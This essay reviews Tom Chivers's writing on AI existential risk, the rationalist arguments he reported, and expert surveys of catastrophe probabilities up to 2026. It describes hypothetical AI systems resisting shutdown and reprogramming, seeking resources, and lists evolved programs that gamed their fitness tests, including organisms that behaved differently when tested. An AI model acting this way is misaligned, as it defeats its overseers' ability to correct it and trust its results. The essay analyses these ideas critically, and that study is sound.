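# Tom Chivers on AI risk, from The AI Does Not Hate You (2019) to 2026

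## Tom Chivers, the rationalists and the argument he reported

Tom Chivers is a British science journalist. His first book, *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019), described a community of people who think advanced artificial intelligence could destroy humanity, and explained why they think so. He has kept writing and talking about that danger, mostly by reporting other people's views on its size and timing.

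He studied philosophy at the University of Liverpool and then for a master's degree at the Centre of Medical Law and Ethics at King's College London. The Transmitter's *Tom Chivers*, a short biography, records that he worked at the Daily Telegraph from 2007 to 2014 and as a science writer at BuzzFeed UK from 2015 to 2018. He went freelance, worked as science editor of the online magazine UnHerd, and in February 2022 joined the i newspaper, as Ahmed reported in *Chivers joins The i Paper as science writer* (2022). By April 2023 he had moved to the news start-up Semafor to write its daily briefing, Flagship. Semafor's *Tom Chivers* page still listed new stories by him in June 2026.

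Weidenfeld & Nicolson published Tom Chivers's *The AI Does Not Hate You* on 13 June 2019 and retitled it *The Rationalist's Guide to the Galaxy* in 2021. His literary agency, Janklow & Nesbit UK, counts the two titles separately on its *Tom Chivers* page and so credits him with four books instead of three. The other two are *How to Read Numbers* (2021), which he wrote with his cousin David Chivers, an economist, and *Everything Is Predictable* (2024), about Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives.

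The rationalists of the later title are the community that grew up around the blog posts of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, and the website LessWrong. They care about clear reasoning, especially the biases that spoil it, and about the risk from AI. Chivers summarises their history in *Maybe the Rationalists are right*, an Irish Times article that appeared with the book. They began in email discussion groups in the late 1990s, as an offshoot of the transhumanists, who hoped to achieve immortality or upload their minds onto computers, and of the singularitarians, who expected AI to bring a glorious future. He admits that many of them are "a strange bunch". But by 2019 concern about AI risk had spread well beyond them. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom ran an institute that worked on it, the standard undergraduate textbook on AI had several pages on it, and two of the three founders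 of Google DeepMind had voiced concern.

The book's original title comes from Yudkowsky, who wrote, "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you," and added that you are made of atoms the AI might use for something else. In *Superintelligence, Rationality, and the Race to Save the World*, Wood (2019) interprets this as a future in which humans are "a kind of irrelevance".

Chivers reported the book largely through conversations in the San Francisco Bay Area, though Yudkowsky would answer only technical questions, and only by Skype, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *Book Review*. Aaronson thought the book was nearly the only study of the rationalists by an outsider that asks whether their ideas are true. He is not a neutral judge, since Chivers counts him as a member of the community. *Book review: The AI Does Not Hate You*, also sympathetic and written by a long-standing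 insider, says the explanations were often "close, but not quite right", and mostly blames the rationalists for that. The argument below is therefore a fair popular version of what the rationalists believed, but Chivers did not necessarily accept all of it.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI about as capable as a human across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at almost all of them. Timelines are estimates of when either will arrive. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers and users actually want. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a comparably bad, permanent loss of humanity's future. Chivers used that wide sense when he talked to the journalist Ian Leslie (2023) in *FLASHPOINTS #10*, but in the Irish Times article he had explained the phrase as "everyone dead". A person's p(doom) is their stated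 probability that AI causes such a catastrophe. These figures come from surveys of AI researchers, from prominent individuals, and from superforecasters, who are people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. When Chivers repeats one, he is reporting an estimate that may differ from his own.

### The broom and the chess program

When Chivers told people what his book was about, they would nod and say: like the Terminator. In those films a military computer system, Skynet, becomes conscious and turns on its makers. He thinks the comparison misleads, because the people he interviewed do not expect an AI to break its programming. They expect it to do exactly what its makers told it to do, and they fear that the instruction will turn out to mean something its makers never intended. (The line under the article's headline warns of "AI going rogue" all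 the same.)

Chivers prefers to illustrate the risk with *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* from Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it keeps going after the cauldron is full. He told Leslie that the fear is not that AI becomes malicious, "it's that it becomes competent". Someone picturing the Terminator would see no reason to worry until machines showed signs of consciousness or resentment, but the broom causes a disaster without either.

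His own example is a powerful system told to rid the world of cancer. Its makers have defined the goal as reducing the number of cancer cells on Earth to zero. Hacking into the controls of nuclear missiles and killing everyone might be easier than curing the disease, and would also bring the number to zero. The usual objection is that such a clever machine would surely realise that nobody wanted this. Chivers answers that it might well realise this but would act no differently, because it selects whatever action lowers the number, and the number doesn't measure what people wanted.

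The next step in the argument concerns a system whose only goal is to win games of chess. It will win more games if it stays plugged in, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off. It will win fewer if somebody reprograms it to care about Monopoly, so it has a reason to prevent that too. It also has a reason to gather resources, because more computing power means better chess. Almost any other goal would give a system the same reasons, which is why the rationalists expect very different systems to behave alike in these respects. Chivers says that the AI will "want" these things, but the word is shorthand for which actions score best against the goal.

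Chivers works through the reprogramming case in *AI: Brooms on a mission*, an extract from the book printed in the Church Times in July 2019. He imagines a system that maximises expected utility. For each action, it multiplies the score of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then takes the action with the highest total. Chivers applies this to Odysseus, who gets 10 points for reaching home in Ithaca, 0 for running aground on the Sirens' rocks, and 1 extra for hearing their song. With wax in his own ears, Odysseus would score 10. If he listened with his hands free, he would steer for the rocks and score 1. Tied to the mast, he scores 11, so he has himself tied up because he knows that once he hears the song he will no longer care about Ithaca.

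The same calculation applies to the broom. Suppose it has a 99 per cent chance of filling the cauldron if nobody interferes, and a 10 per cent chance if somebody rewrites its goal. The broom judges the rewrite by its current goal, so it counts the rewrite as a bad move. Paul Crowley, a Google engineer and rationalist whom Chivers interviewed, extended this to a superintelligent descendant of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov. He said that if such a machine caught itself thinking that something might matter more than chess, it would take care never to think so again, because the thought would not help it win games. Chivers finds this less alien than it sounds, because he would resist if someone offered to alter him so that he didn't mind losing his children and then take them away.

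A fixed goal is dangerous if it is mistaken, but not in itself. Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher, told Chivers that a stable reward function is the first step towards safety, since a cancer-curing machine that switches to ornithology after three days is useless. Holden Karnofsky, whose organisation funds AI safety research, saw a risk in stability, because a world-dominating machine built in 1800 would have locked in the values of that time.

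The reasoning applies only to a system that models the world beyond the board, including itself, and can act there. Deep Blue valued winning, if it valued anything, but it had no representation of its own plug and no move that would protect it. A designer could also try to write a goal that gives weight to the operators' wish to switch the machine off, and whether anyone can do that reliably is a large part of the alignment problem. The insider's *Book review* adds that the chess story explains why a simple system would keep its goal, but that it is less clear a mind with complicated, human-like goals would do the same, because people easily confuse their passing aims with their ultimate ones. Perhaps the Sirens only deceive Odysseus about where the rocks are, without changing his values.

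The argument also depends on how quickly AI could improve, a point Chivers puts first in the Irish Times article. An AI as clever as its makers would "presumably" be as good as they are at programming AIs, so it could improve itself, and the improved version could do so again. The mathematician I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing's, called this an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and Bostrom thinks AI could go from below human level to above it in hours or days. If Bostrom is right, people would have no time to notice a badly chosen goal and correct it.

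Much of the argument depends on that "presumably". A machine that programs as well as its makers would speed up progress, but how much depends on how hard each further improvement is to find and how long it takes to test. Chivers relies on Good's and Bostrom's authority for the claim of a sudden jump and offers no measurements. The *Book review* also complains that he gives only vague hints about why other AIs could not stop a bad one. Many leading rationalists believed that the first system to cross some threshold would gain a decisive lead over the rest. The reviewer calls that position controversial, and if it is wrong, a single faulty goal is much less likely to be fatal.

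### The noughts-and-crosses program

Chivers cites a 2018 paper as evidence that machines already behave like the broom. He writes that researchers evolved an AI to win at noughts and crosses against other AIs, and that its best method was to play impossible moves billions of squares away from the board. Its opponents had to simulate a board that large, ran out of memory and crashed, so the AI won by default.

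The paper, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, by Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), is about software that researchers breed instead of writing by hand. They copy a population of programs with small random changes, score each copy with a "fitness function", and let the high scorers produce the next generation. Lehman and colleagues asked people in the field for stories of experiments that had surprised them, received 90 submissions and printed 32 anecdotes.

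The noughts-and-crosses story is among them, and Chivers has the outline right. In 1997, students in a graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a five-in-a-row tournament on an infinitely large board. Most of the programs searched through possible moves, but one student submitted an evolved neural network that took the board as input and output the coordinates of its move, in a coding that allowed enormous numbers. Networks that opened with a move "very, very far away" won many games, because rival programs expanded their representation of the board to include the distant square and ran out of memory.

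Chivers added the "billions". When he told the story to Leslie in 2023, he described a smaller board, with hundreds of squares, and a move trillions of squares away. These details matter less than his claim that the AI "found" a strategy, which suggests that it had studied its opponents and spotted a weakness. Some networks happened to produce remote opening moves, and selection kept those networks because they won, without any of them working out anything about anyone's memory.

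Lehman and colleagues also file the story under "unintended debugging", their heading for cases where evolution exploits a flaw in software or hardware. Chivers is writing about a different failure, which they call "misspecified fitness functions", where the experimenters asked for something other than what they meant. The tournament fits his point loosely, since winning stood in for playing well. His other example in the article fits better, although he merges two experiments into one. He describes a list-sorting program that deleted the target files so that it could return empty lists and always be correct. In one experiment, a program for repairing faulty code made a sorting routine return an empty list every time, and the test counted an empty list as sorted. In the other, an evolved program deleted the files that held the right answers, after which the test gave full marks to it and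 all its rivals.

The falling tower, which he described to Leslie, has had similar treatment. In 1994 Karl Sims scored simulated creatures on their average ground speed over ten seconds, hoping for legs or a snake-like wriggle. He got tall, rigid bodies that toppled over. The "weights on the top" in Chivers's account sound more like a creature from later work by Peter Krcah, who was trying to breed jumpers. Krcah first rewarded the height of the creature's centre of gravity, and some creatures became towers. He then rewarded the height reached by the block that had started lowest, and got a top-heavy pole that fell on its head and swung its foot into the air.

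Krcah's experience is better evidence for the rationalists than the noughts and crosses, because he saw the loophole, closed it and opened another. A case that Chivers leaves out of the article is better still. Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in isolation and removed the ones that had speeded up. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop copying during it. When he made the test's inputs match the normal environment, they evolved to perform the tasks that made them faster, but only some of the time, so a share of them still passed the test. He eventually succeeded by tracking each organism's line of descent.

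These examples are good evidence for the first step of the argument, that a search process will meet a proxy goal in ways its designers do not want. Lehman and colleagues say this gap between what designers intend and what the process selects for is probably the most common surprise in their field. But they chose the 32 stories for being surprising, so the collection cannot show how often this happens. It also provides no evidence on whether a powerful system would do the same thing catastrophically. The damage in these cases was a lost game or a wasted experiment. People generally noticed, and in program repair a better fitness function or a ban on certain behaviour eventually produced working code. The rationalists would reply that a more capable system might resist correction or improve too quickly for anyone to correct it. In 2019 Chivers had arguments for these claims about self-preservation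 and speed, but no experiments.

### School targets

Goodhart's law, which Lehman and colleagues also cite, holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Chivers illustrates it with GCSEs, the exams that pupils in English schools sit at about sixteen. The share of pupils with grades from A to C was probably a decent guide to how well a school was doing, he told Leslie, until the government began to reward schools for it. Teachers then had a reason to concentrate on children at the border between D and C, and to neglect those who were safely on a B or had little chance of a C.

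The example of teachers is a useful answer to anyone who thinks that understanding a target's purpose would be enough. Teachers understand that purpose, and most took the job because they cared about it, yet the target still distorts what they do. Caring presumably limits how far they go, and a machine that cared only about the target would have no such reason to hold back. The example therefore shows the direction of the effect better than its size.

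In the same interview, Chivers draws another parallel, with biological evolution. Natural selection favours whatever passes on genes, but people do not set out to maximise their descendants. They like sex and ice cream, which used to go along with having descendants and now often don't. He presents this as the same problem, but it is a different one. The teachers pursue a faulty measure that somebody set, whereas humans do not pursue passing on their genes at all, because selection left them with drives that only roughly track it. If training did that to an AI, its makers could write down a perfect goal and still get a system that pursued something else. Chivers's description of an AI as "just maximising the number that you put in its reward function" leaves out that possibility.

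## What he concluded in 2019

Chivers did not think AI was certain to destroy humanity, but he also did not think that outcome was "so unlikely we can ignore it," as he wrote in a passage of the book that the economics blog Marginal Revolution printed before publication. He credited the rationalists with getting "sensible, grown-up people" to discuss the danger, and was glad they did.

This forecast is vague enough that someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent and someone who put it at 60 per cent could both agree with it.

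In the same passage, Chivers sees "a small but non-negligible probability" that people will one day look back and think that Yudkowsky, Bostrom, LessWrong and an older email list called SL4 saved the world. This is not his estimate of the danger from AI, because it requires that AI was heading for catastrophe, that somebody prevented it, and that the rationalists get the credit.

The chance that the rationalists save the world can be very different from the chance of catastrophe. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AI would have a 20 per cent chance of destroying humanity if nobody worked on the problem, that the work has an even chance of preventing this, and that the rationalists would get the credit for one such rescue in five. They would then have a 2 per cent chance of saving the world, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 10 per cent. If the work succeeded nine times in ten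 and the rationalists always got the credit, those chances would be 18 per cent and 2 per cent respectively. Chivers's phrase implies only that he saw at least a small chance of disaster if nobody had worried about it.

### Paul Crowley's remark

Paul Crowley, the Google engineer who imagined the superintelligent Deep Blue, told Chivers, "I don't expect your children to die of old age." Crowley works on cryptography for Android phones, but according to the Church Times extract his chief preoccupation in life is "helping humanity reach the stars" before its own technology destroys it. In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Are you a wamb or a nerd?* (2022), Chivers recalled that Crowley first emailed him after the Telegraph printed his review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, to tell him he had understood the book.

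Chivers made the remark central to the book. It is the title of his introduction, according to the table of contents on Barnes & Noble's site. He also opened the article in The Irish Times with it and returned to it in his verdict.

Chivers explains that Crowley's prediction, though it sounds like one of doom, covers two outcomes. Either AI kills Chivers's children, or it goes so well that they become immortal. Crowley expected AI to change everything within a child's lifetime, but did not say how likely each outcome was. In his verdict, Chivers writes that if Crowley is right and a friendly superintelligence spares the children old age "in a good way", the rationalists may "just plausibly" deserve the credit. That "if" leaves open the possibility that such an AI comes late or never, and his children grow old like everyone else.

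Chivers found it hard to decide what he thought, so he sought help from Anna Salamon of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs courses in reasoning. She took him through a technique called the internal double crux. In an ordinary double crux, two people who disagree look for the single point their disagreement depends on. On Clearer Thinking, Chivers gave the example of school uniforms: if you favour them because you think they reduce bullying, evidence that they don't should change your mind. In the internal version, one person does the same with his own conflicting beliefs. Chivers named the book's second-to-last chapter after the technique, and warned readers that it would sound "a bit mystical and self-helpy".

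Chivers told the head of CFAR, "I'm scared for my children." The Times Literary Supplement called this "a resonant moment", in a review that the publisher Hachette quotes. Church Times' *Mind of its own* (2019), a leading article that ran alongside the extract, says that Chivers cried during his research and that Crowley's words haunted him.

An exercise like this can show a person what he believes, but not whether the belief is true. Being scared also doesn't imply a high probability, since parents are often frightened by risks they know to be small. Chivers admits in The Irish Times that he spends "an awful lot of time" worrying about road accidents.

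### The factor of ten

Chivers reports that in surveys, AI researchers put the chance of existential catastrophe at about 15 to 20 per cent on average. Even if they have overstated the danger tenfold, he argues, there is still "about a 1 or 2 per cent chance" of such a catastrophe in his children's lifetime. He puts their chance of dying in a road accident lower, at about 0.5 per cent.

Exact division gives 1.5 to 2 per cent, which is three or four times the road risk. Chivers could have discounted the researchers' estimate much further, since it would have to be 30 to 40 times too high for the two risks to be equal. His claim is about a catastrophe "in my children's lifetime", so he also needs a date, which he takes from the surveys' median answer that superintelligent AI is 90 per cent likely by 2075. If the 15 to 20 per cent applies only once such an AI exists, the one-in-ten chance that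 it hasn't arrived by 2075 lowers the result to between 1.35 and 1.8 per cent, which is still well above the road risk.

Dividing the risk by ten is equivalent to assuming a 90 per cent chance that the researchers' fears are baseless and the true risk is nil, and a 10 per cent chance that they are about right. To put the risk from AI below the risk from road accidents, a sceptic would have to be about 97 per cent sure that the fears are baseless. Many people who find the subject too much like science fiction would hesitate to claim that. So the calculation is a good reply to anyone who would dismiss the subject just because the experts might be wrong.

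Chivers gives no reason for choosing ten. Road deaths happen every day and officials count them, so there are records to support an estimate of that risk, although he doesn't cite any. The researchers had no past AI catastrophes to check their guesses against, and guesses of that kind could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. If they were too high by that much, the AI risk would be at most 0.02 per cent, a twenty-fifth of the road risk. The researchers might equally have guessed too low, but Chivers leaves that out, presumably because he is arguing with sceptics.

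The comparison is fair for any one child, because the two deaths are equally bad. But it leaves out everybody else, and an existential catastrophe would be far worse than a car crash even at the same odds. Parents also know roughly what to do about cars, but Chivers doesn't tell worried parents what to do about AI.

Neither figure is Chivers's own forecast. He writes of the researchers that "they might be wrong" and works out what would follow if they were wrong by a factor of ten, but he never says that they are. Quoting "1 or 2 per cent" as his p(doom) leaves out that condition.

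The survey result was also easy to misreport. The leader in Church Times said that about one fifth of AI researchers believe AGI would result in existential catastrophe, but the survey had found an average probability of nearly 20 per cent. If every researcher gave a 20 per cent chance, none of them would expect the catastrophe to happen.

### What the reviewers made of it

Most of the reviewers who knew the subject well were already close to the rationalists or shared their worry, so their praise is better evidence that Chivers understood the argument than that he judged it correctly. Wood, who had used Yudkowsky's lines in his own talks for years, called the book's account "friendly, fair-minded, and (occasionally) critical". He already knew about half of the material well, and the book did not change his mind about anything. He thought it "no bad thing" if the book left other readers more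 worried.

Aaronson called the book "a triumph" but did not go as far as Chivers did. He wrote that he still didn't know whether misaligned AI was a risk worth worrying about in his lifetime, his children's, or even the next 500 years. He had long thought the subject a distraction from climate change. He said he had since moved closer to the rationalists because of progress in machine learning, some interesting research papers, the support they gave him during an online row, and his admiration for Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex. A commenter, Matthew Green, objected that the last two reasons had no bearing on whether AI was dangerous. Aaronson agreed that the danger was a separate question from whether the rationalists were good company.

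Peter McCluskey, the long-standing insider who found many of the explanations close but not quite right, raised more detailed objections. He thought it misleading to call the rationalists "thoroughgoing utilitarians". He wrote that the leading rationalists mostly judge actions by their consequences but avoid committing to such a specific moral system, and that they worry about whether they are maximising the right thing.

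McCluskey also noticed a gap in the book's treatment of bias. Chivers spends seven chapters on the subject and ends by warning that knowing about biases can make people more biased, which leaves the reader wondering what would help. McCluskey thought Chivers had met part of the answer at CFAR but failed to recognise it, because he never connects the internal double crux with overcoming bias. He thought Chivers's description of the exercise was excellent but covered perhaps 3 per cent of what CFAR teaches, and compared him to a blind man giving a clear account of "the upper half of an elephant's trunk". Chris Leong, who recommended the book as a first introduction to AI risk, likewise found CFAR "mostly reduced to just double crux".

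Chivers reports that Holden Karnofsky wanted governments and technology companies to sign treaties requiring them to submit any AGI design to outside scrutiny before switching it on. Chivers saw that firms might lie, but McCluskey's most useful objection is that there would be too many designs to inspect, which he considered a worse problem. The plan would suit a project with only a few launches, such as the first moon landing or the first atomic bomb. With software, he expected hundreds of attempts that looked as if they might succeed, and possibly millions of cases where somebody turned on a system with some hope of getting AGI. A developer who altered one setting a day would face a long delay for every version, and so would be strongly tempted to get round the rules. A realistic treaty would have to pick out a few design choices for inspection, and McCluskey saw little sign that experts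 were close to agreeing on which ones.

Steven Poole, a reviewer from outside the community, was less enthusiastic. In *Could AI enslave humanity before it destroys it entirely?* (2019), written for the Spectator, he called the book "pleasantly journalistic if rather dishevelled" and preferred a new one by Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. He thought the AI of the day was good for little more than chess and reading some medical scans. Yet he broadly accepted Chivers's conclusion. He wrote that even if the rationalists were a doomsday movement, people might need to take them seriously, just as they should take seriously the risk of a large asteroid hitting the Earth, because an unlikely event can still cause extinction.

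### Too sympathetic?

Aaronson expected critics to say that Chivers understood the rationalists so well, and agreed with them so often, that he must be "a closet rationalist himself" and could not write about them with detachment. Aaronson partly agreed, writing that the book is what you get if you treat the rationalists as very clever people who might have something to teach you. But he said Chivers also kept challenging the people he met, often with objections that would have refuted their worldview if they had held up. In *A grand anticlimax*, a later post about the New York Times's article on Scott Alexander, Aaronson recommended the book over both that article and a New Yorker piece on the same community.

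The rationalists had feared the opposite. While Chivers was doing his interviews, someone on Reddit warned the others not to talk to him because the book would be a hatchet job. Alexander offered to bet $1,000, payable to charity, that it wouldn't be, and the other man later conceded. On *Discussion thread*, a LessWrong page for readers of the book, one person was impressed "given the suspicion many people had". Another wrote that the chapters on feminism and on the neoreactionaries, a political movement whose members had argued on rationalist sites, made "the sort of defense that Scott Alexander would give". McCluskey wished that Chivers and Yudkowsky would write a book together, and thought this one "a close substitute". Someone who suspected Chivers of being too kind could cite all of this praise as evidence.

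Chivers replied to Aaronson within hours, in the comments under the review. He wrote that he was honoured, and pleased that Aaronson "so clearly understood" what he had been trying to do. He didn't answer the charge that he was a closet rationalist. He came closer to answering it in 2022, when he told Clearer Thinking that he was "a sympathetic outsider" who translated the rationalists' good ideas for everyone else. He said that most of his friends were journalists or people he had known at school, and that he wasn't involved enough to count as a member. In the same interview he said that he had been getting "pretty obsessed" with Yudkowsky's essays before anyone suggested a book, and that since writing it he did "almost everything differently" when it came to arguments.

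So Chivers was an outsider socially more than in his outlook. That need not make his verdict wrong, and it is cautious for a supposed convert. But Crowley, who believed the argument, had helped draw him into the subject, and Chivers took his doubts to Salamon at CFAR. He would have benefited from a reviewer who tested his numbers as a sceptic, but Aaronson, McCluskey and Wood did not question the survey figures.

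## The expert surveys behind his figures

Chivers named no survey in the Irish Times article or in his interview with Leslie, but his numbers are easy enough to trace. His 2019 figures match a poll of 170 people conducted in 2012 and 2013. His 2023 figures mostly match a series of larger surveys led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. He described the later surveys fairly, but he made the older poll sound more alarming than it was and its respondents sound more expert than they were.

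### The 2019 figures

Bostrom ran the older poll with the philosopher Vincent Müller, partly to supply material for *Superintelligence*, the book Chivers had reviewed for the Telegraph. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) explain that they wrote to 549 people in four groups and that 31 per cent replied. The replies came from 43 people who had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI, 72 from two Oxford conferences on AGI, 26 members of the Greek AI association and 29 of the 100 most-cited authors in the field.

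Müller and Bostrom asked experts when there would be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median year for 90 per cent was 2075. Chivers gave this as the date for "superintelligent AI", but it is the date for roughly human-level AI. The survey asked about superintelligence separately, and the median respondent gave it a 75 per cent chance of following within 30 years, though the most-cited authors gave it only 50 per cent. Multiplying medians is crude, but 90 per cent times 75 per cent suggests about a 68 per cent chance of superintelligence by 2105, compared with Chivers's 90 per cent by 2075.

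Müller and Bostrom's averages, including the 2075 median, also exclude the 28 people who answered that the probability would "never" reach 90 per cent. Counting them could only have made the median later.

The "15-20 per cent" for existential catastrophe is almost certainly the poll's mean of 18 per cent. Respondents assumed that human-level AI would exist at some point, then divided 100 per cent among five possible effects on humanity "in the long run", the worst of which was "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The questionnaire did not use Chivers's phrase "everyone dead", so the 18 per cent may include outcomes in which people survive. The question also had no deadline.

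He called the respondents AI researchers, and most were, but not all. Computer science was the main discipline of 107, while 20 were philosophers and 14 were psychologists or cognitive scientists. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, complained that only the 29 most-cited authors were leading experts in AI. The mix of respondents matters because the groups disagreed. The mean probability given to catastrophe was 24 per cent among the AGI conference-goers and 18 per cent at the philosophy conference, but 8 per cent among the most-cited authors and 6 per cent among the Greek researchers. The two conference groups supplied about two thirds of the replies.

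Sceptics may also have been less likely to respond. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, refused to answer and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 other people who hadn't replied and got three answers, too few to show whether non-respondents were more sceptical.

By 2019 there was a better survey. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. The median probability they gave for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 5 per cent. If Chivers had divided that by ten, he would have got 0.5 per cent, the same as his figure for a child's risk of dying on the roads.

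So his comparison depended on which survey he chose and on using the mean. The median is the middle researcher's answer, but a minority of very high answers can raise the mean well above it. Using the mean is defensible when the subject is a disaster, since the minority might be right, but readers would probably take "on average, they thought" to describe a typical researcher.

### The 2023 figures

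When Chivers told Leslie that researchers gave very bad outcomes a probability of "somewhere between 5% and 15%", he was probably combining the median and the mean, which were 5 and 14 per cent in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (Grace, 2023), published just over three weeks before the interview appeared, includes a chart of every respondent's answer. A quarter of them put the probability of the worst outcome at zero, and 48 per cent put it at 10 per cent or more.

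Chivers warned Leslie that some researchers might be "bucketing other bad outcomes in with existential catastrophe". He was right, because the option was worded "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" and respondents had to decide what else it covered.

His date, an even chance of AGI by 2065, is harder to trace to a survey. Grace's surveys gave 2061 and then 2059. Walsh's gave a median of 2065 for robotics experts but 2061 for AI experts. Chivers may have confused the two groups or misremembered, though the four-year difference hardly matters here. He told Leslie that the figure was old and that researchers' dates had since moved closer, which the next survey confirmed.

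For that survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues wrote in October 2023 to everyone they could reach who had recently published at six leading venues. They reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

| Survey | Replies (response rate) | Even chance of human-level AI | Probability of the worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 (31%) | 2040 | mean 18% |
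| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 (21%) | 2061 | median 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 (17%) | 2059 | median 5%, mean 14% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | median 5%, mean 9% |

The dates in the top row are not comparable with the others. Müller and Bostrom asked when machines would do most professions at least as well as a typical human, whereas Grace asked when they would do every task better and more cheaply than people, which is a much more demanding standard.

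In 2022 and 2023 Grace's team also asked directly about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer in 2023 was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. Another version of the question specified the next 100 years, the closest any of these surveys comes to Chivers's "in my children's lifetime". The median answer to that version was 5 per cent and the mean was 14.4 per cent.

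A third version asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by people failing to control AI. This is only one way AI could cause the disaster, so it cannot be more likely than the disaster overall, yet its median was higher, at 10 per cent. Different people answered each version, and in 2022, with about 150 answers to each, the difference could have been chance. It was still there in 2023, with 661 answers to one version and 1,321 to the other. Perhaps a disaster is easier to imagine when its cause is specified.

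### Was a factor of ten enough?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, offers a rough check on Chivers's discount. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts, argued about them in teams and then revised them. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. Months of argument did little to close the gap.

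Chivers would have had to divide the 18 per cent in Müller and Bostrom's poll by 47 to reach the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent. If he had started from the median of 5 per cent in Grace's surveys, he would have had to divide by only 13. The superforecasters' figure is lower than his 0.5 per cent for road accidents, so on their view his children were in more danger from cars than from AI. The tournament's experts gave a figure within a factor of ten of his original number.

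All of these comparisons make the sceptics' case look somewhat stronger than it is. The superforecasters were estimating the chance of extinction alone, before a fixed date, and had to allow for the possibility that advanced AI never arrives. Müller and Bostrom's respondents assumed it would arrive, had no deadline, and could count disasters that left people alive.

The superforecasters' record on AI since then is also poor. They gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The institute checked the forecasts that had come due and found that both groups had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, the superforecasters by more. This is a good reason to distrust their timelines. It is weaker evidence against their extinction forecast, because someone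 can misjudge how fast AI will improve and still be right that it won't kill everyone. But expecting slow progress would have led them to see less danger before 2100, so they would probably have given a figure higher than 0.38 per cent if they had foreseen the pace.

### The surveys of 2026

Grace ran another survey in 2024, and in October 2025 she said its results were still to come. In a newer survey, reported in November 2026 by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. In 2023 Grace and her colleagues had asked what speed of progress would make researchers most optimistic about humanity's future, and about 35 per cent chose a slower pace and 38 per cent a faster one. Opinion seems to have shifted,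 but the questions differ enough that the size of the shift is uncertain. Support for slowing down also doesn't show how high researchers think the risk is, because one who put it at 2 per cent could want a slowdown as much as one who put it at 50.

A poll taken in February 2026, before a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk, produced much higher numbers. Fifty-nine attendees let the organisers publish their answers. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent and the mean was 34 per cent, with answers from 5 to 95 per cent. The question covered all causes, not just AI. Their median date for an even chance of AGI was 2033, with AGI defined as systems that could fully automate more than 90 per cent of the jobs in the 2025 economy.

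The difference between this 25 per cent and the 5 per cent from 2023 does not show that experts had become five times as worried. People mostly join this field because they already think the risk is high. Someone who looked into it ten years ago and put the chance at one in a thousand would probably have done something else, and would not have been at the summit to lower the median.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll at Harvard that adapted the extinction question from Grace's 2023 survey. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40 to 60 per cent band. The Harvard researchers attributed the difference from Grace's result largely to who had chosen to attend, along with changes in the wording and more than two years of progress in AI.

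None of this shows that the people at the summit are wrong, and they have thought about the question for longer than most. Researchers at large are also a selected group, since people who expect little from AI are less likely to make a career of it. But in 2023 Grace asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. She reports in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that those who said "a little" or "very little" also gave a median of 5 per cent for extinction or disempowerment, so an influx of worried respondents cannot explain that figure.

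### Opinion and risk

A more basic objection is that all these surveys measure opinions about the risk, which may have little to do with the risk itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, points out that experts have no track record of predicting AGI, however well they know AI systems. Müller and Bostrom themselves said that they wanted to "gauge the perception" and were not offering well-founded predictions.

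The answers also change with the wording, far more than settled beliefs should. In 2023 researchers gave 2047 as the date for an even chance that machines could do every task better than people, but 2116 when asked about every occupation. Those asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50 per cent put it 17 years away, while those asked for the chance in particular years gave answers that put it 34 years away. The effect was larger when the tournament's organisers polled college graduates on existential risk from AI. Graduates who first saw the odds of some rare events, such as being killed by lightning, gave probabilities nearly a million times lower than the rest.

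Grace doubts that her respondents made a mistake that large. She argues that a researcher who meant one in a million and wanted a whole number would have typed 0 or 1, not 5. Those who had thought most about the subject gave similar or slightly higher answers, though more thought should have lowered the figure if the 5 per cent were a slip.

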